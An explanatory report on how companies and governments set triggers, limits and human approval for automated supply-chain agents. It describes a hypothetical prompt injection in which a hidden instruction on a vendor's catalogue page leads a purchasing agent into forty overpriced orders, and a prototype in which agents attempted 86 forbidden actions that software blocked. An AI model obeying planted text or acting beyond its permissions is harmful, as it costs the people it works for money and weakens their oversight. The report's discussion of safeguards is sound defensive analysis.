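# Human Oversight and Responsibility for Pre-Authorised Actions of Automated Supply-Chain Agents

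## What supply-chain agents are authorised to do in advance

A supply chain is the network of suppliers, carriers, warehouses and buyers through which goods reach the people who use them. Businesses and public bodies have long let computers place routine orders within it. More recently they have begun to use agents, software that can take steps such as placing an order or booking a truck without a person reviewing each one. Some of these steps are pre-authorised actions, which people approve in advance for the agent to take when stated conditions are met. The approval may come months before the agent acts, and nobody has to be on duty when it does.

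According to Zhang (2026), in *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents*, the important change comes when software starts placing orders instead of suggesting them. A bad order commits the company's money, while a bad suggestion wastes some of a buyer's time.

### From a stock count to a binding order

The simplest pre-authorised action is the reorder point, a stock level at which software orders more. Take an invented pump maker that builds one controller chip into every pump; all its figures are illustrative. It uses 1,000 chips a week on average, with a standard deviation of 150, and its main supplier needs four weeks to deliver (the lead time). The usual formula is:

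reorder point = average weekly demand × lead time + safety factor × standard deviation of weekly demand × √lead time

The first part covers what the factory expects to use while it waits. The second part, safety stock, covers unusually busy weeks. If demand in one week is independent of demand in the next, busy and slack weeks partly cancel out, so the standard deviation over four weeks is only twice that of a single week. Safety stock therefore grows with the square root of the lead time. The safety factor reflects how much risk the company will accept. If demand follows a normal curve, a factor of 1.65 leaves the factory with about one chance in twenty of running out before the delivery arrives. The pump maker's reorder point is therefore 1,000 × 4 + 1.65 × 150 × 2, or 4,495 chips.

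Each time a worker takes chips from the store, the stock record changes. The software adds the chips on the shelf to those already on order and compares the total with the reorder point of 4,495. When the total falls to that level, the software fills in a purchase order with the supplier, quantity and contract price, and sends it. The supplier's confirmation usually makes the contract, though under some standing agreements the order alone is enough. Somebody approved the formula, the supplier and the price, perhaps a year earlier, but nobody approved this particular order.

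This version of the formula treats the lead time as fixed, which is its weak point. The pump maker's 495 spare chips last about three and a half days at the average rate of use, so a delivery ten days late would leave the factory more than 900 chips short. Keeping more spares would cover that shortage, but it would tie up money all year against a delay that may never happen. The alternative is to add a second rule that applies only to serious delays.

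### What a language model adds

A fixed rule reads numbers from set fields and always produces the same order from the same numbers. But much of the information in a supply chain is less structured. If a supplier writes that half the chips will ship on Friday and the rest "once the line is running again", a reorder-point program cannot use the message. An agent built on a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can work out which order the message concerns and what has changed.

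According to Microsoft, the Procurement Agent in its Dynamics 365 business software sorts suppliers' emails into confirmations and change requests and identifies the changed fields, and a purchaser can then confirm and apply the changes. Microsoft's *Explain the capabilities of the Supplier Communications Agent* states that the agent leaves an email for a person if its intent is unclear. A feature called impact analysis traces how each change affects safety stock, production and customer deliveries, so that purchasers can quickly accept the harmless ones. Microsoft says follow-up emails to suppliers can be sent immediately or held as drafts for human review, so whether the agent acts or only proposes can depend on a setting.

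According to S&P Global (2025), Jason Traff, who runs the transport-software company Shipwell, told a conference in September 2025 that agents are strong at adapting to new variables, while AI-based workflow automation is strong at recognising patterns and handling sets of complex rules. Traff sells this kind of software, and in practice the two overlap, since a company can put fixed rules around an agent. But the difference still affects what a manager is approving. A manager who sets a reorder point can calculate beforehand every order the software will ever place, whereas a manager who approves a language-model agent is approving a range of possible orders. The limits of that range matter much more because the agent's reading of messages and records determines which order goes out.

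### The pump maker's contingency rule

A contingency rule sets those boundaries for a disruption. It specifies which actions the agent may take if the disruption occurs, and the limits on those actions. The pump maker's rule covers late chip deliveries.

| Part | What it fixes | The pump maker's rule (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The measured condition that brings the rule into force | The main supplier reports a delay of more than ten days |
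| Permitted action | What the agent may then do | Buy chips from an approved backup supplier |
| Limits | Caps on what the agent may do alone | Up to 6,000 chips, at up to $12 each (the contract price is $10) |
| Escalation | When the decision passes to a named person | Any order above $75,000 |
| Expiry | When the approval lapses | None |

Zhang similarly advises companies to encode spending limits, approved suppliers, substitution rules and escalation triggers in machine-readable form before any automated purchase. It is also easy to forget an expiry date, and without one, an approval that made sense in January still holds in November, when the backup supplier may have changed its prices or its factory.

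The rule's human check does not apply to ordinary orders. The largest order that respects both caps is 6,000 chips at $12 each, which comes to $72,000. A person would see an order only at $75,000, and no single order within the caps can reach that amount unless freight or duty raises the total.

One night a duplicated data record reports a delay that has not happened. The agent buys 6,000 chips from the backup supplier at $12 each and spends $72,000, within every limit. The main supplier then delivers on time. So far the damage is modest: about six weeks of extra stock, at $12,000 more than the contract price. But the backup's chips carry a shorter warranty, which the rule did not mention, and the factory builds them into pumps. Defects later force a recall that costs $400,000, more than five times the value of the order. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

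Zhang describes a similar hypothetical case in which a manufacturer's purchasing platform, working within preset tolerances, moves orders for electronic components to a second supplier during a shortage. The parts arrive on time but under different warranty terms and dispute procedures, and weeks later defect rates rise. The purchasing team must then find out whether anyone explicitly authorised the substitution and whether the rule required an equivalent warranty.

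In Zhang's case the shortage is real, which helps to separate two faults in the pump maker's story. The agent bought the chips that night because of the false record, but it could buy them on worse terms because of the gap in the rule. If the delay had been genuine, the agent would have bought the same chips and the recall could still have followed. A plain program with the same trigger and no language model would also have placed the order.

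### What companies have deployed

It is hard to establish how much of this happens in practice, because most of the public information comes from companies describing their own systems or from firms selling software or legal advice.

Walmart (2025) reported that its Self-Healing Inventory system detects overstocks and automatically redirects the goods to stores that need them, and that it had saved more than $55 million. The tools labelled "agentic" in the same statement only answered employees' questions about short deliveries and recommended next steps. In a later statement, Walmart went further and described agents that take part in "deciding where inventory lives" and in coordinating delivery. Supply Chain Dive quoted Indira Uppuluri, the company's head of supply-chain technology, describing systems that correct problems "without requiring constant manual intervention". But in an interview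 published by CFO Dive (2026), Uppuluri said that after a sudden fire, systems come up with actions and employees implement them. It seems that Walmart's software handles some everyday imbalances alone but only gives advice in at least some emergencies, which are the situations contingency rules are meant to cover. Moving stock between a company's own stores also differs from the pump maker's case because it creates no contract with an outsider.

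*Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, makes bolder claims. It reports that Walmart uses autonomous replenishment and rerouting across its fulfilment network, and that agents autonomously manage "approximately 40%" of freight-forwarding operations at Flexport, which arranges shipping for other businesses.

The 40% figure may be right, but it is too poorly sourced to support an argument. CallSphere's *Agentic AI in Supply Chain*, a blog post from a company that sells AI voice agents, attributes it to a Flexport announcement of March 2026 but lists no source. Flexport's website advertises AI that spots problems, calculates the fix "and executes it". Flexport (2026) announced an agent that pools a customer's shipments into shared containers after the customer has chosen whether to favour cost, speed or emissions. Neither page contains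 the 40% figure. Nor does The Loadstar's report of a talk that Flexport's chief executive, Ryan Petersen, gave at a shipping conference in March 2026. Petersen spoke of speeding up efforts to automate large parts of the work, and of the company's own people solving problems on the ground from more than 40 offices.

Flexport's newest product comes closer to the pump maker's situation. Since November 2026 all its clients have been able to connect their own AI agents to its platform, and an agent can book freight at a negotiated rate without anyone opening the platform, according to Newsroom America's *Flexport Opens Its Freight Platform to AI Agents With MCP* (2026), which relays the company's announcement. People have settled the price beforehand, and the agent makes the commitment. The freight broker C.H. Robinson (2026) reported millions of automated shipping tasks and, in another statement,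 hundreds of agents working on jobs that include pricing, orders, routing and invoicing. These counts do not separate bookings from status updates, so readers can infer little from them about how much money the agents can commit.

Several of the better-described purchasing agents do not place orders themselves. Farmlands Cooperative, a farmer-owned rural supplier in New Zealand, uses Microsoft's agent to read suppliers' emails and summarise the requested changes for staff to approve. Microsoft reports that the agent automates half of the cooperative's purchase-order email and should save about 20 hours a week. GrubMarket, a food-distribution and software company, introduced an agent in November 2026 that drafts purchase orders from invoices and receipts, and staff can review each draft before they create the order. *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors' Purchase Orders* (EconoTimes,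 2026) notes that the company gave no accuracy results. By contrast, the software company Levelpath claims that its agent runs purchasing from the first request through to payment, with human oversight of selected decisions (Lagonsin, 2026, *Levelpath launches Ranger AI for autonomous procurement*).

PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, the shipping line Maersk and the telecoms group Vodafone run AI negotiators that agree binding terms with suppliers. On the seller's side, five agents at Unilever read, check and enter emailed and paper orders in about 90 seconds, down from 15 to 20 minutes, according to PYMNTS's *Unilever Cuts Order Processing to 90 Seconds With AI Agents* (2026). If the pump maker's backup supplier had such a system, the time for anyone to notice the false delay and withdraw the order could shrink to minutes.

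These accounts show that companies let software act alone in at least some of three situations: when they already own the goods, when people have fixed the price, or when the deal is one of very many. The accounts are much weaker evidence that agents routinely switch suppliers in a crisis, whatever forecasters expect by 2029. Walmart and Flexport do not disclose their agents' spending limits in these statements, so an outsider cannot tell how wide the permissions are.

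### Four kinds of failure

The law firm Foley & Lardner describes four hypothetical scenarios that manufacturers should expect. Each has a clear mechanism, but they are not evidence of how often such things happen.

- **Excess stock.** An agent misreads duplicated or mistaken demand data and orders too much. The manufacturer pays to store the surplus, writes some of it off and may end up in a dispute over cancellation.
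- **Stockouts.** An agent that is trying to free up cash cuts safety stock on the basis of outdated supplier data. When demand arrives the production line stops, and the company misses deliveries and pays for rush freight.
- **Needless freight.** An agent mistakes a lag in the data for a late shipment and pays for air freight. The original goods then arrive on time.
- **Goods damaged by rerouting.** An agent sends a temperature-sensitive shipment around a forecast bottleneck, along a route with extreme temperatures that ruin it.

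The pump maker example combines the first and third of these, a duplicated record and a delay that never happened. The second can come directly from the reorder-point formula. If the agent used an outdated lead time of two weeks instead of the current four, the reorder point would drop to about 2,350 chips (again an illustrative figure), and the chips would run out more than a week and a half before the next delivery.

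Bad or stale data causes the first three scenarios, and a spending cap would reduce the loss in two of them. A cap would not help with the stockout, where the agent buys too little, and would do little about the spoiled cargo, since the new route may cost no more than the old one. A company that limits only spending leaves half of Foley & Lardner's list uncovered, along with the pump maker's warranty.

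A loss like the pump maker's $400,000 (an illustrative figure) raises three questions. Who set the ten-day trigger and the $12 price cap, and should that person have considered the warranty? Who could have intervened that night, before the backup supplier confirmed the order? And who is accountable for the recall? It could be the operating business, which uses the agent to act for it; the system maker, which developed or sold the agent; or a trading partner, such as the supplier of the faulty chips.

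## Who sets the triggers, limits and approved actions

In most companies, the power to spend money starts with the board of directors. The board keeps the largest commitments and passes the rest down through a written schedule called a delegation of authority. It might let the chief executive sign for up to $1 million, the head of purchasing for $75,000 and a buyer for $10,000 (illustrative figures). The heads of finance and purchasing turn these powers into working limits for each kind of goods. When the company installs an agent, somebody in purchasing or IT enters some version of those limits into the software.

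That last step settles important details, though it looks clerical. A schedule of signing powers does not specify what counts as a delay, whether ten days means calendar days or working days, or how many records must agree before the software treats a delay as real. In the pump maker's case, whoever configured the trigger let one duplicated record satisfy it, and that choice did more to release the $72,000 (an illustrative figure) than any decision by the board.

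The system maker also helps set the rules, because software arrives with default settings that busy staff often leave unchanged. For example, a Microsoft setting controls whether the system sends follow-up emails to suppliers at once or holds them as drafts. A company that never checks this setting has still delegated a decision, perhaps without anyone there knowing it. Foley & Lardner advises manufacturers to write down which order values, volumes and routing changes must go to a person, and to repeat them in the agreement with the software's seller. One practical reason to follow this advice is that someone has to look at the settings to fill in the contract.

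Nobody in this chain should be able to delegate more authority than they hold. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the same principle to agents that pass work to other agents. They also illustrate how instructions degrade. If each handover preserves 97% of the original intention, a chain of five agents loses about 14% of it and a chain of ten about 26%. The 97% is an assumption, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure it, but a board's instructions can also easily pass through five handovers before someone enters them as settings.

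Staying within somebody's signing limit is not enough, however, because the limit was designed for someone working at a human pace. A head of purchasing who signs a dozen orders a month remembers the last one and would probably query a third identical order in a day. Zhang points out that companies built their purchasing controls around human review cycles, and that agents can make decisions in seconds that once took hours or days. If the pump maker's $75,000 limit came from a manager's signing power, the company applied it without the slow pace that had made it safe.

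### Why the writer of a rule should not approve it

In ordinary purchasing, one person requests goods, another approves the order, the warehouse confirms that the goods arrived, and the accounts department pays. Auditors call this separation of duties, and it makes it hard for any one person to create and conceal a false purchase. A pre-authorised action removes the approval of the individual order. Whoever writes the rule for releasing orders in effect approves every order released under it, so someone else has to approve the rule.

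A buyer who could both write and approve a rule might name a friend's company as the backup supplier, set the price cap well above the market price and choose a trigger that fires often, and every order would still pass every check. Honest mistakes are probably more common. People read their own rules with the purpose in mind and have trouble seeing what is missing. The pump maker's rule covers lateness, quantity and price, which are what buyers worry about. A quality engineer or a lawyer would have been much more likely to ask about the warranty, so it helps if the approver comes from a different department.

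The same reasoning applies to the records a rule depends on, because someone who cannot change the rule can still steer the agent by adding a company to the approved-supplier list or editing an expected delivery date. Small firms may not have enough staff to separate these duties, in which case the owner usually reviews the rule changes and the resulting orders at fixed intervals.

Convenient software can weaken the separation between setting limits and approving orders. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) sets out layered rules for Flowr, a group of agents that forecast demand and order stock for supermarket chains. Some rules apply to every agent, some to one process or one agent, and some only in particular situations. The system keeps old versions of the rules and records each decision in a log whose existing entries cannot be changed. Operators can rewrite rules,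 read the log and answer escalations through a single interface. That would be useful in an emergency, but unless the company gives different users different permissions, one person could loosen a limit and approve the resulting order minutes later.

Their rules also contain a conflict that a second reader might have caught. One rule for all agents forbids irreversible actions without human confirmation, and gives purchase orders as an example. Another requires human approval for orders above $10,000. Since the general rule takes precedence, read literally, every order needs human confirmation and the $10,000 threshold has no effect. The authors presumably meant smaller orders to go through without it, because a further rule mentions human approval "where applicable". An agent that reads the rules as text could interpret them either way.

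### Who can commit a government

Public bodies write the delegation of authority into law. In the United States, contracting officers sign contracts for federal agencies, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *1.602-1 Authority* (2026) allows them to bind the government only within the authority delegated to them. They must receive clear written instructions on the limits of that authority, and the public must be able to find out those limits.

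A supplier can often hold a private company to an order that looked properly authorised, but suppliers to the US government take a bigger risk. According to *Subpart 301.6—Career Development, Contracting Authority, and Responsibilities*, part of the US health department's purchasing rules, commitments by people without delegated contracting authority do not bind the government. Officials may be unable to approve such a commitment afterwards, and a contractor who follows the wrong official's instructions works at its own risk. The text is about human officials, but a supplier that accepted an automated agent's order beyond any officer's authority would seem to be in much the same position.

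*Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, from the law firm Burr & Forman, quotes a US government statement that its own personnel will choose the winning bidder and that it "will not delegate decision-making authority to any AI tool". This keeps the authority with officials but doesn't determine how much of the deciding they do. Tillipman, writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes a hypothetical official who is short of staff and time, and whose AI assistant has rated the proposals, drafted the reasons and recommended a winner. The official finds no apparent errors in the fifty-page report and adopts it as the agency's decision. If a losing bidder sues, the agency may be able to show what the tool produced but not the reasoned judgement that the law requires.

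Albania appeared to go much further. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system named Diella as a minister. Its primary function was to manage and award all public contracts, according to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025). The legal basis was uncertain. The president had asked Rama to form a government, and analysts said this gave him authority for Diella's "creation and functioning", according to Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*. When journalists asked whether the appointment broke the constitution, the president did not call it a ministerial post. Within days the avatar addressed parliament in a speech that described it as "not here to replace people", as Semini (2025) reported in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*.

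There is no public evidence that Diella has awarded a contract. It began as an assistant on the government's online services portal, and in February 2026 it was technically still a chatbot, according to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026). Six months later, Rama planned for it to help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders "eventually", but the government had not fully set out how, according to *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026). The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, then aimed to bring AI into public procurement by the following autumn, as the government's Media and Information Agency reported in *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

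In November 2026 Rama announced that the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. Diella would assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers. It would also oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of budget ceilings and the evaluation of bids. Humans will still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Rama had introduced Diella as the system that would award every public contract, but more than a year later the plan is for it to assist the officials who award them.

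Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the state IT agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews reported in August that the investigation was continuing without indictments, and that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. But if Diella ever scores bids, whoever chooses the criteria and their weights could favour a bidder without deciding the award directly. Officials' discretion over awards would pass to the people who write the scoring rules, and anyone offering bribes could target them instead.

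### Working out a limit

Companies often pick a round number for a spending limit, but simple arithmetic can give a better starting point. Suppose a person reviews an order before it goes out. The review saves money only if the order is wrong and the reviewer notices, while the company pays for the review every time. Review therefore pays when

p × d × L > c + w

where p is the chance that the order is wrong, d the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong order, L the loss if a wrong order goes out, c the cost of the review and w the cost of waiting for it.

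Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of orders are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones, and a wrong order loses 30% of its value. Reviewing an order then saves on average 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.36%, of its value. If a review costs $40 and waiting costs nothing, the saving exceeds the cost for orders above about $11,100. The table shows how a disruption changes this threshold.

| Situation (all figures illustrative) | Chance of error | Cost of review and waiting | Review pays above | Average saving from reviewing a $72,000 order |
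|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 2% | $40 | about $11,100 | $259 |
| Disruption, errors unchanged | 2% | $240 | about $66,700 | $259 |
| Disruption, more errors | 10% | $240 | about $13,300 | $1,296 |

Disruptions make waiting expensive, which is a reason to let the agent do more alone, but they can also make data less reliable, which is a reason to restrict the agent. In this example, a fivefold rise in errors almost cancels a sixfold rise in the cost of reviewing, so the threshold changes little.

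The pump maker's $75,000 limit is too high in all three situations, though only slightly if waiting costs $200 and the error rate stays at 2%. To justify the limit, waiting would have to cost at least $230 an order at a 2% error rate, or $1,310 at a 10% error rate.

Bandara and colleagues take the cautious side of this trade-off. During a supplier disruption, their rules send every change of supplier to a person, whatever its value, because the risk is higher. The pump maker's rule instead lets the agent switch suppliers on its own only during a disruption. The cautious rule is right if disruptions increase errors more than they increase the cost of waiting, but Bandara and colleagues give no measurements of either.

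Most firms could estimate the cost of a review from wages and minutes. The other inputs are much harder to come by:

- **The error rate (p).** Companies count a wrong order only if someone discovers it, and most of their records come from ordinary weeks.
- **The catch rate (d).** To measure it, a company would have to slip known errors into its reviewers' work, and the answer may differ by type of error. A phone call to the main supplier would have exposed the pump maker's false delay, but not the shorter warranty.
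- **The cost of waiting (w).** It may be close to nothing if the backup supplier has plenty of chips, and enormous if another customer will take the last of them before morning.
- **The loss (L).** Rare disasters can distort the average. Thirty per cent of a $72,000 order is $21,600. If one wrong order in fifty led to a $400,000 recall, the average loss would rise by $8,000, to $29,600 (illustrative figures again). Few companies have had enough recalls to know whether one in fifty is anywhere near right.

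The inequality also ignores reviewers who block good orders. Counting those mistakes would raise the thresholds somewhat.

A second weakness is that the inequality treats each order as a separate gamble, whereas one error can spread through many orders. Darapaneni and colleagues offer a model that allows for this. They ask what share of its actions, a, an agent should take without review, and write the average cost per action as

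T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here c is again the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β reflects how much that harm grows as unreviewed actions build on one another. If errors do not spread (β = 0), the company should review everything when h is greater than c and nothing when it is smaller. If they do spread, the total cost is lowest when the agent acts alone on a share of actions equal to (c − h) / (2βh), provided that this lies between 0 and 1. With β at 1.5 and h at 30% of c, that share is about 78%. If h rises to 80% of c, it drops to about 8%.

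The model treats all actions alike and in effect assumes that reviewers catch every error, so it cannot replace a threshold based on order size. The paper also describes the model's parameters as "not estimated anywhere". The model is still useful for showing that the danger of an unreviewed order depends partly on how many others go unreviewed.

### Why a cap on each order does not cap the total

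Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical manufacturer whose agent may reorder consumables for up to 50,000 rupees at a time. The agent reads a vendor's catalogue page containing a hidden instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. It complies and, before the monthly review, buys from that vendor forty times at 20% above the market price.

Each order stays within the 50,000-rupee limit, but forty orders at that limit total 2 million rupees, of which about 333,000 is overpayment. If a clerk had misread the page, someone would probably have pointed out the mistake after one bad order, but the agent repeats the error until the page is removed or someone stops it.

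The pump maker's rule has a similar gap. It lets the agent buy up to 6,000 chips but does not specify whether that limit is per order or per delay. If the false record came back every night for a week and the agent applied the cap to each order, it could commit $504,000 (an illustrative figure) without any single order reaching the $75,000 at which a person sees it.

A cumulative limit closes this gap by capping the total the agent may commit over a period. Before each order, the software adds the new amount to everything the agent has committed in, say, the past 30 days, including orders that suppliers have not yet invoiced. If the total would exceed the cap, the order goes to a person. With a cap of 200,000 rupees, the agent in the hypothetical would have stopped after four full-sized orders, having overpaid by about 33,000 rupees.

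A spending cap that resets each calendar month lets an agent spend the whole allowance on 31 January and again on 1 February. A rolling 30-day window prevents this. If several agents share a budget, one program has to keep the running total and reserve the money before it releases an order. Otherwise two agents can each read a balance of $50,000 and both spend it.

Spending caps do not control what the agent buys or from whom. An approved-supplier list restricts whom it buys from, and works better if each entry records what the company has approved the supplier for, since the company may have inspected a supplier's cables but never its chips. In one of Bandara and colleagues' scenarios, a manipulative message led an agent to consider contacting an unlisted supplier, but the agent checked the list and looked for a verified alternative. A list would not help against the catalogue page if the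 overpriced vendor was already on the list. The manufacturer would have needed to compare the vendor's price with an independent one.

Substitution rules set the conditions under which one part or supplier may replace another. If the pump maker had required the backup supplier's warranty to be at least as long as the main supplier's, the rule would have stopped the order that night, even though the software still treated the delay as real. The company would have had to store each warranty period as a number, because the software could not compare terms that appeared only in a scanned contract.

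Price limits can also fail when they move with the market. In another of Zhang's hypothetical cases, a company ties automated orders to a commodity price index. During a brief price spike, the system buys slightly above historical thresholds but within its programmed tolerance, and the invoices differ from the expected cost by 12%. The supplier insists that the order was valid, while the purchasing team denies that the system had authority to pay such a price in a volatile market. Zhang warns that smaller suppliers may be paid late because of such disputes. A fixed ceiling on top of the index, such as the pump maker's $12, would have made the limit of the system's authority clear, but it would also have stopped some purchases that the company wanted.

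The pump maker's rule has no expiry date. With one, someone would have to approve the rule again. A contingency rule also needs a condition that ends each use, so that the agent stops buying from the backup once the main supplier has shipped. The situational rules in Flowr work this way, switching on when a disruption starts and off when it ends.

### Turning authority into something software can check

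Before software can apply a limit from a policy document, someone must turn it into fields that a program can compare, such as a supplier number, a part number, an amount and a date. Spending caps and supplier lists are easy to convert. Zhang also wants purchasing systems to take account of the applicable law and the cancellation window when they commit to an order, and to keep enough records to reconstruct the authority, data and rules behind it. These requirements are harder to encode, because whether a buyer may cancel can depend on how a court reads the contract.

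Companies must also decide where the check takes place. Bandara and colleagues put the rules into the language model's own instructions. Before each important action, the model checks its plan against the rules, then proceeds, revises the plan or passes the decision to a person. The rules can therefore use ordinary language, such as "similar quality", that a simple program could not apply. But Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, and that cleverly worded text can cause it to break its rules.

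Darapaneni and colleagues instead place the check at the point where the agent calls another system to act. When the agent tries to place an order, a separate program compares it with the stored limits and returns allow, review or deny. Text on a vendor's web page may influence the model, but it does not change that comparison. The separate program seems clearly better for limits on money, quantities and named suppliers. The model's own judgement is still useful as an extra reason to stop, as long as it cannot override a refusal.

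All of these checks happen inside the buyer's systems, where the seller cannot see them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets the seller inspect a mandate, which is a digitally signed statement of what a person has authorised an agent to buy. The signer's device produces the signature from a secret key and the exact contents of the mandate. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one digit of the mandate has been changed.

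A buyer who is present signs a mandate for a particular basket of goods at a particular price, while a buyer who will be absent can sign an intent mandate in advance, setting out what the agent may buy and under what conditions. In the version Google published in 2025, an intent mandate could name permitted sellers and products, require that the purchase be refundable, and carry an expiry time. Such a mandate is close to a contingency rule that a stranger can verify. Google designed the protocol around payments, but many industrial buyers order first and pay an invoice weeks later, so a company like the pump maker would need to attach something similar to the order itself.

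A valid signature proves that someone with the key approved those exact terms and that nobody has changed them since. That would have been valuable evidence in Zhang's dispute over the price spike, provided the mandate stated a maximum price. A signature does not prove that the signer had the power to spend the company's money. A buyer with a $10,000 signing limit can sign a mandate for $75,000 unless the company ties each key to its schedule of delegated powers. A signature also does not prove that the mandate's conditions have been met. If the pump maker had signed its contingency rule as a mandate, the backup supplier could have checked it on the night of the false record and found nothing wrong.

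## Approval beforehand or intervention by exception

A buyer who had seen the pump maker's order before it went out could have phoned the main supplier and learned that there was no delay. Some people therefore favour approval beforehand, in which an agent makes no large or irreversible commitment until a person has agreed to it. Others think a company placing thousands of orders cannot work that way. They prefer intervention by exception, in which people set limits, watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong.

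### The case for asking first

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that people face more risks as they hand more control to an agent. Mitchell and colleagues propose banning agents that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. The pump maker's agent picks from a fixed set of actions, which puts it lower on their five-level scale, among the semi-autonomous systems they prefer. Their proposal therefore doesn't require a signature on every large order, but most of their reasons also apply to purchasing.

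One risk is that steps which look safe separately can combine into something harmful. The pump maker's agent read a delivery record, chose an approved supplier and stayed under a price cap, and none of those steps would have raised concern by itself. Another is that people are more likely to misplace their trust in a system that is usually right. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that an agent given access to a bank account to make purchases could empty it. In early 2025 they wrote that technology companies were holding back from releasing agents that buy on their own, but Google's payments protocol followed later that year.

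Their closing example comes from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were flying towards North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "human judgment and contextual understanding remain essential, particularly for high-stakes decisions". The example supports a slightly narrower claim, that human judgment helps when people have a second source to check. A buyer who saw only the pump maker's false record would probably have approved the order too.

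The argument for approval beforehand is strongest for commitments that nobody can undo. If the company can cancel an order free of charge until Friday, finding a mistake on Thursday is nearly as good as preventing it. Once the supplier has confirmed, cancelling usually needs the supplier's agreement. The size of an order is a poor guide to how much money it puts at risk. For example, $72,000 of standard chips that the supplier will take back may risk less than $30,000 of parts cut to a special design (illustrative figures).

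### What happens at an approval gate

An approval gate is the point in the software where an order stops and waits for a person to approve it. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) describe one in a procurement example in *Agent-Native Applications*. A supplier offers a multi-year exclusive contract, which the buyer's agent may not accept alone. A separate layer of software between the agent and the outside world intercepts the commitment before it reaches the supplier.

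The purchasing director then sees the proposed terms, the evidence about the supplier, the market analysis and the rule that caused the escalation. The rule helps the director decide what to check, such as the budget when a contract is above the value limit or the supplier when it is new. The director can approve, refuse or change the contract, and the software records the decision and carries it out. Routine reorders go through without waiting for approval.

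The agent resumes only after a decision, so an unanswered request leaves the order unplaced, and a gate with one reviewer stops all large purchases when that reviewer is on holiday. Companies therefore need a deputy and a time limit after which the request moves to that person. They also need to tie each approval to the exact order. Otherwise the agent could change the quantity or supplier afterwards, and the company would buy something the director had not approved. Luo and Leon-Garcia know of no commonly adopted standard for how the pause should work or what the reviewer should see.

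They also built a small prototype and ran a supply-chain example on it 50 times. On average, the agents made about 32 requests to other systems in each run and stopped for human review about nine times. In half of the runs, the researchers showed every agent the full list of tools, including those it had no permission to use. The agents attempted 86 forbidden actions in those runs, and the software blocked them all. A script played the reviewer and approved everything, so although the prototype is evidence that software can hold an order for review, it didn't test how well people decide.

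### The case for stepping in by exception

Nine reviews are manageable if such a run happens once a day. But a hypothetical company that places 1,000 orders a day and spends six minutes reviewing each one would need 100 hours of review a day, or more than twelve full-time reviewers.

Guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) tries to deal with this problem. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched it at Davos in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The revised *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) states that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale".

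IMDA wants companies to limit the possible damage before the agent starts work, by restricting the systems it can reach and the actions it can take. People then concentrate on a few significant checkpoints. The framework distinguishes four levels of human involvement:

- The agent proposes, and a person reviews and approves every action.
- The agent and a person work together, with approval at significant steps such as any payment.
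- The agent works alone and needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
- The agent works alone while people observe, and they may audit its actions afterwards.

IMDA adapted these levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025). As written, the pump maker's rule belongs to the third level, but its $75,000 threshold almost never applies, so in practice the company is at the fourth.

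IMDA's framework also recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, much as Mitchell and colleagues might, but it differs from them in treating a reviewer's attention as limited and easy to waste. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, and advises companies to track how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond. Response times can reveal inattention, since a reviewer who approves a long contract in four seconds has not read it. Override rates are harder to interpret, because a reviewer who never objects may have an excellent agent or may have stopped checking its work.

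In 2026, Microsoft told NIST, the US standards agency, that agents should escalate only uncertain or higher-impact actions. Anthropic and Perplexity warned NIST that people who see too many requests start approving them without scrutiny. All three companies sell agents, and customers will buy more of a product that interrupts them less. But Luo and Leon-Garcia, who favour approval gates, also accept that frequent requests can make reviews worse. Experiments on reviewers are needed to determine whether this happens and how badly.

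### Watching orders and reviewing them in batches

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three common arrangements: approval before an action, review after it, and triggers that stop the agent when a sign of risk appears. A company can choose among them separately for each task and tool. The same agent could therefore reorder screws freely, show a buyer its freight bookings at the end of the day, and wait for permission before changing supplier.

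Monitoring saves effort because a person reviews only the orders that software flags. Suppose an agent places 100 orders a day, two of them wrong, and an alarm catches 80% of the wrong orders and mistakenly flags 5% of the good ones. On average, a person will then review 6.5 orders a day, about one in four of them wrong, and two wrong orders will slip through every five days. But an alarm detects only what somebody thought to measure. An alarm for unusual suppliers would have flagged the pump maker's order, while one for unusual prices might not have, and neither would have alerted anyone to the warranty.

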